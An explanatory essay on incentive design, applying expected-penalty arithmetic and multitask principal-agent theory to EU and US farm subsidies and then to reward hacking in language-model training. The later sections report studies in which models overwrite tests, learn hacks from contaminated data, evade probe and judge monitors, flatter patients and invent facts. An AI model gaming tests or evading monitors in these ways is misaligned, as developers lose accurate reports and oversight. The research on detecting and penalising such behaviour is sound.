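The theorem's guarantee is also easy to lose in practice. *TACO* (2026) rewards a model according to how much using a tool improves its answer. This reward has the form of a difference in potentials, but the paper claims no exact guarantee, because the training algorithm rescales rewards within groups of attempts and the potential is only an estimate. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller to decide what a language model should do next, proves a version of the theorem for tasks of fixed length. It also shows that rewarding each "check" or "revise" action can encourage unnecessary ones, and in its experiments the controller is rewarded only for the quality of the finished work.

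## How large the penalty and how frequent the check must be

A condition that measures the right act can still leave that act profitable. The penalty needed to prevent this depends on how often the designer checks and how much the agent gains from the act.

### The farmer's calculation

Suppose a farmer receives a payment *T* on condition of meeting a standard, and breaching the standard would earn the farmer an extra *G*. Inspectors visit the farm in a given year with probability *q* and find any breach on a farm they visit. The government then withholds a share *f* of the payment. A farmer who complies ends the year with *T*, and one who breaches the standard ends it, on average, with *T* + *G* − *qfT*. The breach therefore pays if

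*G* > *q* · *f* · *T*.

Under the EU's 2013 rules, inspectors generally checked 1% of recipients, and the usual cut for a breach was 3% of the payment. At those rates, a farmer who receives €10,000 a year and breaches a standard can expect to lose 0.01 × 0.03 × €10,000, or €3 a year. If the payment is €200 a hectare, the expected loss is 6 cents a hectare, and few standards cost so little to meet.

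The table shows how often inspectors would have to check this farm before the expected loss matched the gain.

| Gain from the breach | Check rate needed with a 3% cut | Check rate needed if the farmer loses the whole payment |
|---|---|---|
| €3 | 1% | 0.03% |
| €60 | 20% | 0.6% |
| €300 | 100% | 3% |
| €1,000 | No rate is enough | 10% |

A larger cut is cheaper for the government than more frequent checks, because it needs no extra inspectors. But the government cannot withhold more than it pays. If it checks 1% of farms, a farmer can expect to lose at most 1% of the payment, or €100 in this example.

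The size of the payment therefore limits how demanding the standards can be. Matthews (2013), in *Greening agricultural payments in the EU's Common Agricultural Policy*, argues that conditions on direct payments compete with voluntary contracts that pay farmers for extra environmental work, although many people regard the two as complementary. The formula gives one reason to agree with him. A government that moves money from direct payments into contracts reduces *T*, and therefore the expected penalty for breaching the standards.

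### Audits in Europe and the United States

In 2015, cross-compliance applied to 7.5 million farmers and about €47 billion of payments, according to the European Court of Auditors (2016). That is roughly €6,300 per farmer, so at the usual inspection and penalty rates, the average farmer could expect to lose less than €2 by breaching a standard. If every farmer had breached one, the cuts would have totalled about €14 million.

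*Auditors raise concerns on CAP cross-compliance system* (Public Finance Focus, 2016) reports that the European Commission did not have enough information to judge whether cross-compliance worked. The Commission's performance indicators left out how many farmers were breaking the rules, and it had no reliable estimate of what the system cost. The auditors questioned organisations that run the system or advise on it, and visited Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Their audit does not establish whether farmers were meeting the standards.

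American farmers have much more to lose. Under the Food Security Act of 1985, producers qualify for most federal farm benefits only if they limit erosion on highly erodible land and do not turn wetlands into cropland, as the Congressional Research Service's *Conservation Compliance and U.S. Farm Policy* explains. A farmer who fails to follow an approved conservation plan for erodible land loses eligibility for programmes such as commodity support and crop insurance, according to Farm Bill Law Enterprise's *Conservation Compliance 2023*. This makes *f* close to 1 instead of 0.03. There are exceptions, including one for farmers who acted in good faith.

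The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the US Department of Agriculture enforces the wetland rule. Its report, *Farm Programs* (2021), states that the department checks about 1% of the land the rule covers each year. The department waived the penalty in 81% of the cases in which farmers claimed good faith.

Suppose a farmer receives $40,000 a year in benefits and would lose them all if caught draining a wetland. With a 1% chance of a check, the expected loss is $400. If the farmer can claim good faith and has an 81% chance of a waiver, the expected loss falls to $76. Farmers who get a waiver keep their benefits only if they take steps towards compliance within a year, according to South Dakota News Watch's *Lack of enforcement allows some South Dakota farmers to illegally convert wetlands*. County committees, often made up of other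 farmers and sometimes of neighbours, decide who gets a waiver.

A drained wetland stays drained, so inspectors have more than one chance to find it. But if the chance of a visit is 1% a year, the chance of at least one visit in ten years is still below 10%. In that time the farmer may have harvested ten crops from the land.

The department found fewer than five violators a year on about 417,000 tracts of land in North and South Dakota between 2014 and 2018, according to Agri-Pulse's *NRCS agrees to use risk-based approach on wetlands compliance, says GAO*. If inspectors checked 1% of those tracts at random and missed nothing, only about one tract in a thousand had a violation. But inspectors who overlook violations would report equally low numbers. GAO found enforcement in the region sparse and inconsistent, so the count is weak evidence of how many farmers complied. A 2003 GAO audit also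 found that the agency responsible for these checks applied the erosion and wetland rules inconsistently.

The 2003 audit also noted that more than a billion tons of soil eroded from American cropland each year. That total does not show whether the erosion rule worked, because the loss might have been larger without it. A better test would compare erodible fields whose owners depend on federal benefits with similar fields whose owners do not.

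GAO recommended directing checks to the tracts most likely to have violations, for instance by using records of how many acres farmers cultivate each year. Suppose inspectors can visit 10 of 1,000 farms, and 50 have recently expanded their cropland. Random visits give every farm a 1% chance of a check. If all 10 visits go to the 50 expanded farms, each of those has a 20% chance, and the expected loss for a farmer with $40,000 in benefits at stake rises from $400 to $8,000 without more inspectors. The other 950 farms then have no chance of a check, so it makes sense to keep a few visits random.

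### Why farmers may comply anyway

A farmer who followed the European calculation would breach any standard that cost more than a few euros to meet. Many farmers probably comply anyway, for reasons that the formula omits or that make its terms larger than they appear.

One is that compliance often costs nothing. In 2015 the EU introduced a "greening" payment for practices that benefit soil, carbon storage and wildlife. The European Court of Auditors' *Greening* (2017) found that the requirements largely matched what farmers already did, and estimated that the payment had changed practice on only about 5% of EU farmland. Greening was separate from cross-compliance, but if the basic standards are similarly undemanding, *G* is zero for most farmers and they would comply even without checks.

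The expected loss may also exceed €3, because repeated or intentional breaches bring larger cuts, some of the standards are laws with their own penalties, and other people may report breaches that inspectors would have missed.

Farmers act on how likely they think a check is, which may differ from the official rate. A farmer who thinks there is a 10% chance of losing the whole €10,000 has an expected loss of €1,000. Even a small risk may be unacceptable to a farmer whose farm would run at a loss without the payment. Some farmers would also feel bad about polluting a stream or breaking the law.

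A government needs to know which of these reasons applies before it changes the penalty. If meeting the standard costs farmers nothing, a larger penalty won't change their behavior. If they comply because they overestimate the chance of a check, publishing the true rate could reduce compliance. Comparing compliance before and after a change in the check rate would help show which reason applies, but the authorities would first have to measure compliance reliably.

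### Exemptions for small farms

In 2024 the EU exempted farms of up to 10 hectares from conditionality checks and penalties, and the 2025 amendment to its farm rules also exempts small farmers. According to the broadcaster Antena 3, Romania's agriculture ministry proposed rules for 2026 under which farms of up to 10 hectares would face no conditionality checks or penalties, and farms of up to 30 hectares would face none for the crop rotation standard. Certified organic farms would automatically count as meeting six of the standards.

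For an exempt farm, *q* is zero. At €200 a hectare, a 10-hectare farm receives €2,000, so at the 2013 rates the exemption lowers its expected penalty from 60 cents to zero. Farmers who decided by the formula would behave as before. The exemption matters more for those who complied because they feared an inspection or thought the rules applied equally to everyone.

The argument for exempting them is that checking a farm can cost more than the penalty. If a visit costs the authorities €300, they spend five times the €60 they can withhold from a farm with a €2,000 payment. The Commission initially estimated that the whole package of 2025 changes could save farmers up to €1.6 billion a year and national administrations more than €200 million, according to the farming news site Agriland.

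A size limit can also create an incentive. A Romanian farmer with 31 hectares has a reason to give one up to escape the crop rotation rule, which would not be the case if the payment were unconditional. If rotating crops costs €1,000 a year, escaping the rule is worth €1,000 to a farmer who obeys it, but only the expected penalty of €1.86 to one who already ignores it.

### Satellite checks

Satellites can raise the check rate far more than extra inspectors could. If they show every breach of a standard, *q* rises from 1% to 100%, and the expected loss on a €10,000 payment rises from €3 to €300. A farmer still profits from a breach worth more than €300 unless the government also increases the cut.

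The EU requires national authorities to monitor farmland remotely and assesses the quality of those systems every year. The Brussels Times reports that from 2026, the assessments cover only eligibility conditions that can be checked from a distance, mainly with the EU's Copernicus satellites. The Commission expects the new rules to reduce the need for farm visits.

A satellite can show that a farmer has ploughed a field, but not how the farmer stores pesticides or treats a sick calf. For standards like these, *q* still depends on visits and paper records. If authorities replace visits with satellites, the expected penalty rises for some breaches and falls for others.

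### The Council's position on rules after 2027

In October 2026, EU farm ministers agreed on part of their position on farm support for 2028 to 2034, but they still have to negotiate that position with the European Parliament. The text, the Council of the EU's *Regulation establishing the conditions for the implementation of Union support* (2026), would have each country define which land qualifies for payments, within EU limits.

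One of those limits affects the cost of complying. Land could stay eligible if the farmer stopped farming it because of obligations under EU law or under national schemes that serve the EU's environmental aims. Countries could extend this to obligations under other national laws that serve the same aims.

Without such a rule, a farmer could lose subsidy by obeying a standard. Suppose a standard requires the farmer to leave one hectare unfarmed, and unfarmed land earns no payment. Complying then costs the farmer the crop and €200 in subsidy, while the expected penalty for ignoring the standard is about €3. If the hectare stays eligible for payment, the farmer loses only the crop.

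### The same calculation in AI training

A developer who trains a model to write code has a similar problem. Suppose the model earns 1 if its program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. An honest attempt passes with probability *s*. A hack, such as replacing the tests with ones that always pass, earns 1 every time unless the developer detects it. If a detector catches hacks with probability *d*, and detection costs the model *p*, a hack earns 1 − *dp* on average. Hacking pays if

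1 − *d* · *p* > *s*.

Rearranging gives 1 − *s* > *dp*, which has the same form as the farmer's condition. The gain from the breach is 1 − *s*, the extra reward the model gets by hacking instead of trying honestly. The detection rate *d* corresponds to the farmer's chance of a check, and *p* to the amount the farmer loses.

The harder the task, the smaller *s* is and the more a hack gains. Hard tasks therefore need the strongest checks.

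| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Gain from hacking | Detection rate needed if a detected hack earns 0 | Detection rate needed if it earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 90% | 45% |
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 50% |

The relevant chance of success is the model's chance at the moment it could hack. A model may begin a problem with a 50% chance of solving it, try several approaches and find that none works. Its chance of passing honestly is then close to zero, and it gains by hacking unless *dp* is at least 1. An average success rate can hide this, because the model may solve the problems it can and hack the rest.

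### Penalties in Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task in which they could measure hacking exactly. The model has to combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two files, one for its solution and one containing the test that grades it, and it earns its reward if the test passes. A separate check, which does not affect the reward, shows whether the answer solves the original problem. If the test passes and the separate check fails, the model has hacked by changing either the test or the problem.

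Without a penalty, any model that does not solve every problem earns more reward by hacking. Yet only two of the eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. The formula compares the rewards for each behaviour, but training can reinforce a behaviour only after the model has tried it, and most of these models may hardly ever have tried hacking.

Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. As is common practice, they kept every solution that passed the test, although about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. After this training, reinforcement learning led two models that had not hacked before to do so in more than 96% of their final answers. A third model of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B, still hardly hacked. In a separate test with smaller models and a fixed set of 2,000 examples, hacking began earlier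 when a larger share of the examples contained cheating.

The researchers tried penalties on the model that was most prone to hacking. A correct solution earned 1, a failed one earned 0 and a hack earned 1 − *p*, with *p* set at 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75. A hack in this task requires changing the test or the problem, so a program can easily detect it by comparing the files with the originals. If every hack is detected (*d* = 1), hacking earns a higher average reward than an honest attempt when 1 − *p* is greater than *s*, the success rate of honest attempts. The smallest penalty therefore removes the incentive to hack only if honest attempts succeed more than 75% of the time, while the largest does so if they succeed more than 25% of the time.

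All three penalties reduced hacking below 20%, and the larger ones worked better. The model also kept improving at the real task. On HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% without a penalty to 15% as the penalty increased.

Even the largest penalty left a hack worth 0.25, more than a failed attempt earns. A model that could not find the answer still gained by hacking, which may explain why some hacking remained. In the imitation data, o4-mini had cheated when it could not find a correct solution. A penalty of 1 or more would remove the gain, provided the detector caught every hack.

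Removing the cheating examples before training worked even better than the penalties. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems, the highest share in the experiment. The researchers had to check whether each of the 15,600 solutions was correct, but only once.

### Monitors that make mistakes

Most hacks are harder to recognise than an edited file, so developers use monitors that sometimes miss a hack or flag an honest answer. If a monitor flags honest attempts with probability *e*, an honest attempt earns *s* − *ep* instead of *s*. Hacking then pays if

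1 − *dp* > *s* − *ep*.

False alarms weaken a penalty because the model can lose reward even when it doesn't hack. If *d* and *e* are equal, a penalty of any size has no effect on whether the model hacks.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this with a small open-weight language model that could overwrite the tests for its code. The model earned a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. In the standard setting, it lost 3 for a flagged answer. The researchers trained each version ten times, with the data in a different order each time.

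They first simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time by reversing 10% of the true labels at random. With this monitor, a hack earns 3.5 and loses 3 nine times out of ten, so it averages 0.8. The model was solving about 35% of the problems when hacking usually began, so an honest attempt averaged 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. Honest attempts earn more, so the model has no incentive to hack on a typical problem. But on a problem that it solves less than 20% of the time, an honest attempt averages less than 0.8, and hacking earns more even with this monitor.

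The same arithmetic applies to real monitors. Wong and colleagues tested a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activity) and a judge (another language model that grades the answer). The table uses the detection rates they measured before training and the same 35% solve rate.

| Monitor | Hacks it flags | Honest answers it flags | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
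|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Judge: Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 5% | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Judge: Qwen3 235B | 67% | 4% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Although the Qwen judge classified 86% of the answers correctly, seemingly close to the simulated monitor's accuracy, it missed a third of the hacks. Hacking and honest work therefore earned about the same reward. With the probe, hacking earned clearly more reward than honest work. In the experiments, most runs with the Qwen judge or the probe ended in hacking.

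Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection, so a detection rate measured before training may overstate how much the detector will catch later. Before training, the Qwen judge and another judge, GLM 5.1, both caught 67% of hacks. After training, the model solved 19.4% of new problems when GLM had been the monitor and 12.7% when Qwen had been. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

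Changing the size of the penalty had the effects that the formula predicts. Penalties worth half the reward for a correct solution did not stop the hacking. If an honest attempt passes 35% of the time, a hack that loses only half its reward still earns more on average, even with perfect detection. Larger penalties suppressed hacking better, but they could also leave the model giving almost no correct answers. This happened in 40% of the runs in one setting, where the penalty rose with the monitor's suspicion score, up to twice the reward for a correct solution. If a correct solution earns 1 and the penalty is 2, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success and a 10% chance of a false alarm earns 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 on average, so the model gains nothing by trying.

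Wong and colleagues also tried dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. Even with perfect labels, hacking occurred in four of ten runs. An answer that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem did not count as a hack, so it stayed in the data and received its reward. The model therefore kept learning to overwrite tests, with no penalty to discourage it.

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Every run hacked on problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, but only 60% of runs did so on problems that it initially solved 49% of the time. The formula alone would predict hacking in both cases, since hacking is always worthwhile when nothing detects it. The difference probably arises because a model that often succeeds honestly gets more practice at honest solutions before it discovers the hack. Training the easy runs for twice as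 long changed little, so easier problems seem to do more than delay hacking.

In another of their tasks, the model gave medical advice to patients who suggested their own diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a doctor's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. It could earn about 0.75 on average by always agreeing with the patient, but it initially matched the doctor on only about 25% of the training questions. Agreeing with the patient therefore earned more than trying to answer correctly, even though a correct answer earned twice as much as a wrong one that agreed with the patient. The researchers made the monitors flag more answers and used easier questions, and with the judge they also chose a more capable model. These changes reduced the hacking by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained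 without the loophole.

Results were mixed for a model that wrote short biographies and earned extra reward for the number of factual claims, true or not. The improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but the improved probe reduced invention by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the invented biographies in earlier data but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. These results all come from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers knew about in advance. A developer who does not know what the hack looks like will find it harder to build a good monitor.

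### Prohibitions without a penalty

If a developer tells a model not to hack but nothing detects hacks, *dp* is still zero and a hack still earns the full reward.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested this on four open-weight models. They trained the models on difficult programming contest problems, with rewards based on a test system that had known weaknesses. The instructions described three ways to cheat and then requested, allowed or prohibited their use, or added nothing. One version of the prohibition described cheating as something "only dangerously misaligned AIs" would do. The researchers used a stricter test system, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the programs worked.

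The prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it modestly, but did not prevent it in any of the four models. By the end of training, the models passed many more of the reward tests but still solved almost none of the problems, so nearly every program that passed was a hack. With *s* close to zero, hacking gained almost the whole reward. The instructions also explained how to cheat, which probably made the hacks easier to discover than an ordinary prohibition would have.

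Khalifa and colleagues tried prohibitions too, and theirs kept hacking below 20%. But the share of problems the model really solved fell to zero with the stricter wording and settled near 40% with the milder wording. Their arithmetic problems were much easier than the contest problems, so the model had less to gain by cheating. In both experiments, a prohibition could make a model less likely to try a hack, but any hack it did try still earned the full reward.

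## What the measure leaves out

Frequent checks and a large penalty can stop the act that a condition measures, but the harm may then move to something the condition doesn't measure. A farmer who takes a payment to stop cropping one field may plough up another. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drop the lessons that no test covers. In both cases the measure improves, but whoever designed the payment may still be worse off than before.

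### Tasks that compete for attention

Many employment contracts specify a fixed wage, although economic theory once implied that employers should tie pay to output wherever they could measure it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained these fixed wages by pointing out that most jobs include several tasks, some hard to measure. A bonus for the measured task encourages people to work harder but also draws their attention away from the other tasks.

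Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in writing and speaking. The critics would rather pay a fixed wage.

The best bonus depends on how much of the unmeasured task the teacher gives up for each extra unit of the measured one. Let *B*₁ be the value to the school of one more unit of basic skills, which tests measure, and *B*₂ the value of one more unit of higher-order thinking, which they don't. The teacher already teaches some thinking skills without a bonus. If one more unit of basic skills displaces *k* units of thinking skills, and the teacher doesn't mind an uncertain income, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

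best bonus = *B*₁ − *kB*₂.

The table uses a value of 1 for each task.

| How the tasks interact | Thinking skills lost per extra unit of basic skills (*k*) | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other easier | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither affects the other | 0 | 1 |
| They partly compete | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| They compete for the same hours | 1 | 0 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work is finished on time, but not how carefully it is done. Suppose the builder will happily work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, then makes speed pay better than care, so the builder stops taking care. If careless work is worthless to the homeowner, the best contract has no bonus.

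This result holds only under two strong assumptions, that the hours are perfectly interchangeable and that the job is worthless without care. If the tasks compete only partly, a smaller bonus is usually better than none, as in the table.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point to fast-food chains. Franchisees, who run their own restaurants, kept at least 90% of any extra sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the theory, ownership explains the difference. A franchisee also gains from the restaurant's long-term value, so has a reason to look after it, but an employed manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. The pattern fits the theory, though chains may also franchise the restaurants that are hardest to supervise.

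An employer has other ways to protect an unmeasured task. It can restrict activities that compete for the worker's time, or give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong bonuses only to the first. It can also choose someone who already cares about the unmeasured task. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) shows that a company with a social mission may do best to appoint a manager who favours the mission more than the company's investors do. The company can then reward profit strongly, because the manager's concern for the mission offsets the incentive to neglect it.

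### Baker's formula

A measure can also distort behaviour when tasks do not compete. The economist George Baker analysed this problem in 1992, and in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) he describes a measure by two properties. Distortion is the difference between what the measure rewards and what the designer wants, and risk is how much it varies for reasons the agent can't control.

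Gibbons (2001) works through a simple version without risk in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit this version to Feltham and Xie. The agent chooses two acts, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at a cost of ½*a*₁² + ½*a*₂². The designer wants the target, *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂, but pays *b* for each point on the measure, *g*₁*a*₁ + *g*₂*a*₂. The weights *f* and *g* are how much each act adds to the target and to the measure.

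One more unit of the first act earns the agent *bg*₁ and costs *a*₁, so the agent stops at *a*₁ = *bg*₁, and likewise at *a*₂ = *bg*₂. Subtracting the agent's costs from the value of the acts gives a total of

*b*(*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) − ½*b*²(*g*₁² + *g*₂²).

This is largest when

*b* = (*f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂) / (*g*₁² + *g*₂²),

or (*f*·*g*)/(*g*·*g*) for short. If the designer could dictate both acts, the total would be ½(*f*·*f*). The best bonus achieves a share of this equal to (*f*·*g*)² / ((*f*·*f*)(*g*·*g*)), which is the squared cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights.

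| Measure weights, if the target weights are (1, 1) | Best bonus | Share of the attainable value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 100% |
| (2, 2) | 0.5 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 50% |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.4 | 10% |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0% |

With weights of (1, 0), the measure ignores the second act. The best bonus is 1, which leads the agent to do one unit of the first act and none of the second, so the total is ½ instead of 1. A larger bonus would only make the agent do too much of the first act.

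With weights of (1, −1), the second act helps the target but lowers the measure. Suppose a government wants farmers to graze their grassland and let their hedges grow, but it pays for land free of woody plants. At a bonus of 1, the farmer does one unit of grazing and cuts the hedges back by one unit. The benefit and the damage cancel out, but the farmer has spent 1 on the work. The total is therefore −1, and the government does better to pay nothing on this measure.

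A measure should be judged by whether the acts that raise it also raise the target. Gibbons uses Baker's work to show why designers can be misled if they look only at whether the two rise and fall together. A company's earnings and its share price may move together closely because both respond to the business cycle. But a manager rewarded for this year's earnings can still neglect long-term investment, which matters for the share price.

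As Gibbons notes, the cost formula in this example leaves out competition for the agent's attention. A bonus on the first act therefore never reduces the second, so the designer still pays the full bonus of 1 when the measure ignores the second act. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the acts do compete, the best bonus on the same measure may be zero. A designer therefore has to know both what the measure omits and whether the bonus will lead the agent to do less of it.

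### Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program

The Conservation Reserve Program (CRP) pays American farmers about $2 billion a year to take cropland out of production under contracts of 10 to 15 years. The government can easily count the enrolled acres, but the programme's environmental benefit depends on how much land farmers crop in total, including land the contracts do not cover.

Slippage occurs when changes elsewhere undo part of a programme's effect. In *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program*, Wu (2000) gives two reasons for it. Retiring cropland reduces the harvest, which may raise crop prices and make it worthwhile to plough other land. Farmers may also replace retired fields with new ones, for example because they still have the machinery and time to farm.

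Both effects fit the definition of a reintroduced incentive. If the government paid the same money unconditionally, farmers would have no fields to replace and prices would not rise from the loss of cropland. Higher prices can affect even farmers who receive nothing from the programme.

Wu estimated that for every 100 acres retired in the central United States, farmers converted 20 acres of other land to crops. This cancelled 9% of the reduction in water erosion and 14% of the reduction in wind erosion. Both figures are below 20% because converting an acre added less erosion than retiring an acre prevented.

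Roberts and Bucholtz (2005), in *Slippage in the Conservation Reserve Program or Spurious Correlation?*, reproduced Wu's results but disputed the cause. Farmers choose whether to enrol, so regions with high enrolment may differ from others in ways that also affect ploughing. Where much of the land is marginal, farmers might retire more fields and plough more new ones, even if retiring land did not cause the new ploughing. After correcting for this and other statistical problems, Roberts and Bucholtz found "no convincing evidence of slippage".

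They also argued that Wu's data could not measure slippage caused by prices. Higher crop prices encourage ploughing in regions with little retired land as well as in those with a lot, so comparing those regions can miss the effect.

Wu replied in *Slippage Effects of the Conservation Reserve Program* (2005) that the programme's rules and data did not support the claim about enrolment, and that statistical tests had not detected the problem. The tests used differences in how easily soil erodes, which affect enrolment. Roberts and Bucholtz (2006) answered that erodible land probably differs in other ways that affect ploughing, so the tests could not settle the question.

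Later work looked at the two causes separately. *Evaluation of the Conservation Reserve Program* followed individual farms through the US agricultural census. It found that the programme led farmers who enrolled part of their land to convert, on average, 25% of their uncropped land to crops. This percentage can't be compared directly with Wu's because it is a share of uncropped land, while Wu's is a share of retired land. If a farmer retires 100 acres and has 40 acres of uncropped land, converting a quarter of it adds 10 acres of crops, which is half of Wu's rate. With 80 uncropped acres, it would add 20 acres, which equals Wu's rate.

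In *The Relevance of Offsetting Policy Effects*, Carey used county data from 1980 to 1993 to estimate the price effect for wheat. He calculated how much land retirement raised the price of wheat, then how much farmers' plantings responded to it. He estimated slippage of between 8% and 23%, a wide range that shows the estimate is uncertain, and he covered only one crop.

Slippage probably exists, but its size is uncertain. The regional comparison that Roberts and Bucholtz criticised supports it, but so does evidence from individual farms and from prices. The programme's net effect also depends on how much of the enrolled land farmers would have stopped cropping anyway. Hellerstein's *USDA Land Retirement Programs* cites a 2003 estimate of about 8%. If Wu is right that slippage offsets 20 of every 100 enrolled acres, then enrolling 100 acres reduces cropland by roughly 100 − 8 − 20 = 72 acres,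 compared with 92 if there is no slippage.

Subsidies that leave the land in production can cause slippage too. Choices' *Conservation, the Farm Bill, and US Agri-Environmental Policy* gives the example of a government sharing the cost of practices that reduce fertiliser runoff. Each field then pollutes less, but farming becomes more profitable, which encourages farmers to expand. If runoff per acre falls by 20% and the farmed area grows by 5%, total runoff falls by only 16%.

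### Payments for practices that farmers already follow

The EU's greening payments had a different weakness: they required very little of farmers. In 2011 the European Commission proposed reserving 30% of each country's direct payments for farmers who grew several crops, kept their permanent grassland and set aside areas for wildlife. It preferred this to more voluntary environmental contracts because it doubted that such contracts would cover enough of the land where farming did the most damage.

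While the law was still under negotiation, Matthews predicted that greening would survive with "very limited impact". Farmers' groups objected to the cost, and national governments to the complexity. The Commission also wanted to avoid threatening farms' viability or unduly complicating the policy, and conditions within those limits are unlikely to require much change.

In 2017 the European Court of Auditors estimated that greening had changed practice on only about 5% of EU farmland, which fits this prediction. If the payment is €80 a hectare, the government spends €8,000 on 100 hectares to change practice on five of them, or €1,600 for each hectare changed. The 5% figure does not measure how much wildlife or soil benefited from those changes. It also leaves out any harm that the conditions prevented by stopping farmers from abandoning good practices.

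### Paying for ecological results

Many conservationists would rather pay for the wildlife or habitat itself than for a list of practices. The Burren, a limestone upland in the west of Ireland, has flower-rich grassland that depends on winter grazing by cattle. From 2010, a government programme there scored each field of this grassland from 1 to 10 and paid more per hectare for higher scores. Advisers looked at how thoroughly the cattle had grazed the field, how much dead grass remained, and whether scrub was spreading. Farmers decided how to improve their scores, and the programme also helped pay for work such as clearing scrub and repairing walls.

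A single score can reward several acts at once and discourage doing too much or too little. An undergrazed field would comply with a limit on cattle numbers, but it gets a lower Burren score. In Baker's terms, the score's weights are closer to the target's than the limit's are.

But a farmer who grazes a field well can still lose money after a drought. Astrid Zabel and Brian Roe examined this trade-off between distortion and risk for conservation payments in 2009. If the farmer dislikes risk, a bonus of *b* has an extra cost of ½*rb*²σ², where *r* is the strength of that dislike and σ² is the variance in the score that the farmer can't control. Adding this to the earlier example gives a best bonus of

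*b* = (*f*·*g*) / (*g*·*g* + *r*σ²).

Suppose again that the target weights on the two acts are (1, 1). Inspectors can measure one practice exactly, but it covers only the first act. A habitat score covers both acts but varies with the weather.

| Payment based on | Cost of risk (*r*σ²) | Best bonus | Share of the attainable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The practice | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| The habitat score | 0 | 1 | 100% |
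| The habitat score | 1 | 0.67 | 67% |
| The habitat score | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The habitat score | 6 | 0.25 | 25% |

Payment by results is better here as long as *r*σ² is below 2. Averaging scores over several years would reduce the risk. So would a fixed payment that covers most of the farmer's costs, if it makes the farmer less worried about a bad year. A small farm that depends on the subsidy may still prefer payment for a practice.

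Scoring the habitat also leaves ways to game the payment. A farmer can protect the scored fields and move the heaviest grazing or fertiliser use to fields outside the scheme, which is slippage within the farm. A farmer who can predict the inspection date can tidy a field just beforehand. An adviser who wants to keep a farmer as a client has a reason to score generously, so the programme needs independent checks.

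Paying for a high score rewards farmers whose fields were already in good condition, so part of the money changes nothing. If the government paid only for improvement, it would avoid that expense but give farmers a reason to let their fields decline before the first inspection, much as an expected update of base acres gives them a reason to plant more.

### Multitask theory applied to AI evaluation

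AI developers face the same choice of what to measure. A coding model's tests may check whether a program works but not whether other programmers can maintain it. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply multitask theory to this problem and call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

In their model, an output has *N* qualities, and the evaluation covers only *K* of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort among all *N*. The designer gives quality *i* a weight of *w*ᵢ, and the evaluation rewards each quality it covers with a weight of *r*ᵢ. The system behaves as if it gave a covered quality the weight

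λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ,

and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the score drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's goals that it has absorbed.

Wang and Huang prove that in this model a quality the measure doesn't cover never gets more effort than the designer would choose and, under the usual conditions, gets less. The designer therefore gets less than the best possible total value. The proof does not show how large the loss is.

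In an invented example, a coding model divides its effort between correctness, which the tests cover, and ease of maintenance, which they don't. The designer gives each quality a weight of 1, and correctness also has a weight of 1 in the test score. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the designer would divide the effort equally.

| How far the score drives behaviour (λ) | Effort spent on maintenance | Loss compared with an equal division |
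|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 23% |

All three rows confirm the theorem, but a developer might ignore a loss of 0.1% and would worry about one of 23%. Wang and Huang also call every such loss "reward hacking", which is broader than common usage. Their definition covers a model that spends slightly too little effort on readable code, even if it doesn't cheat on any test.

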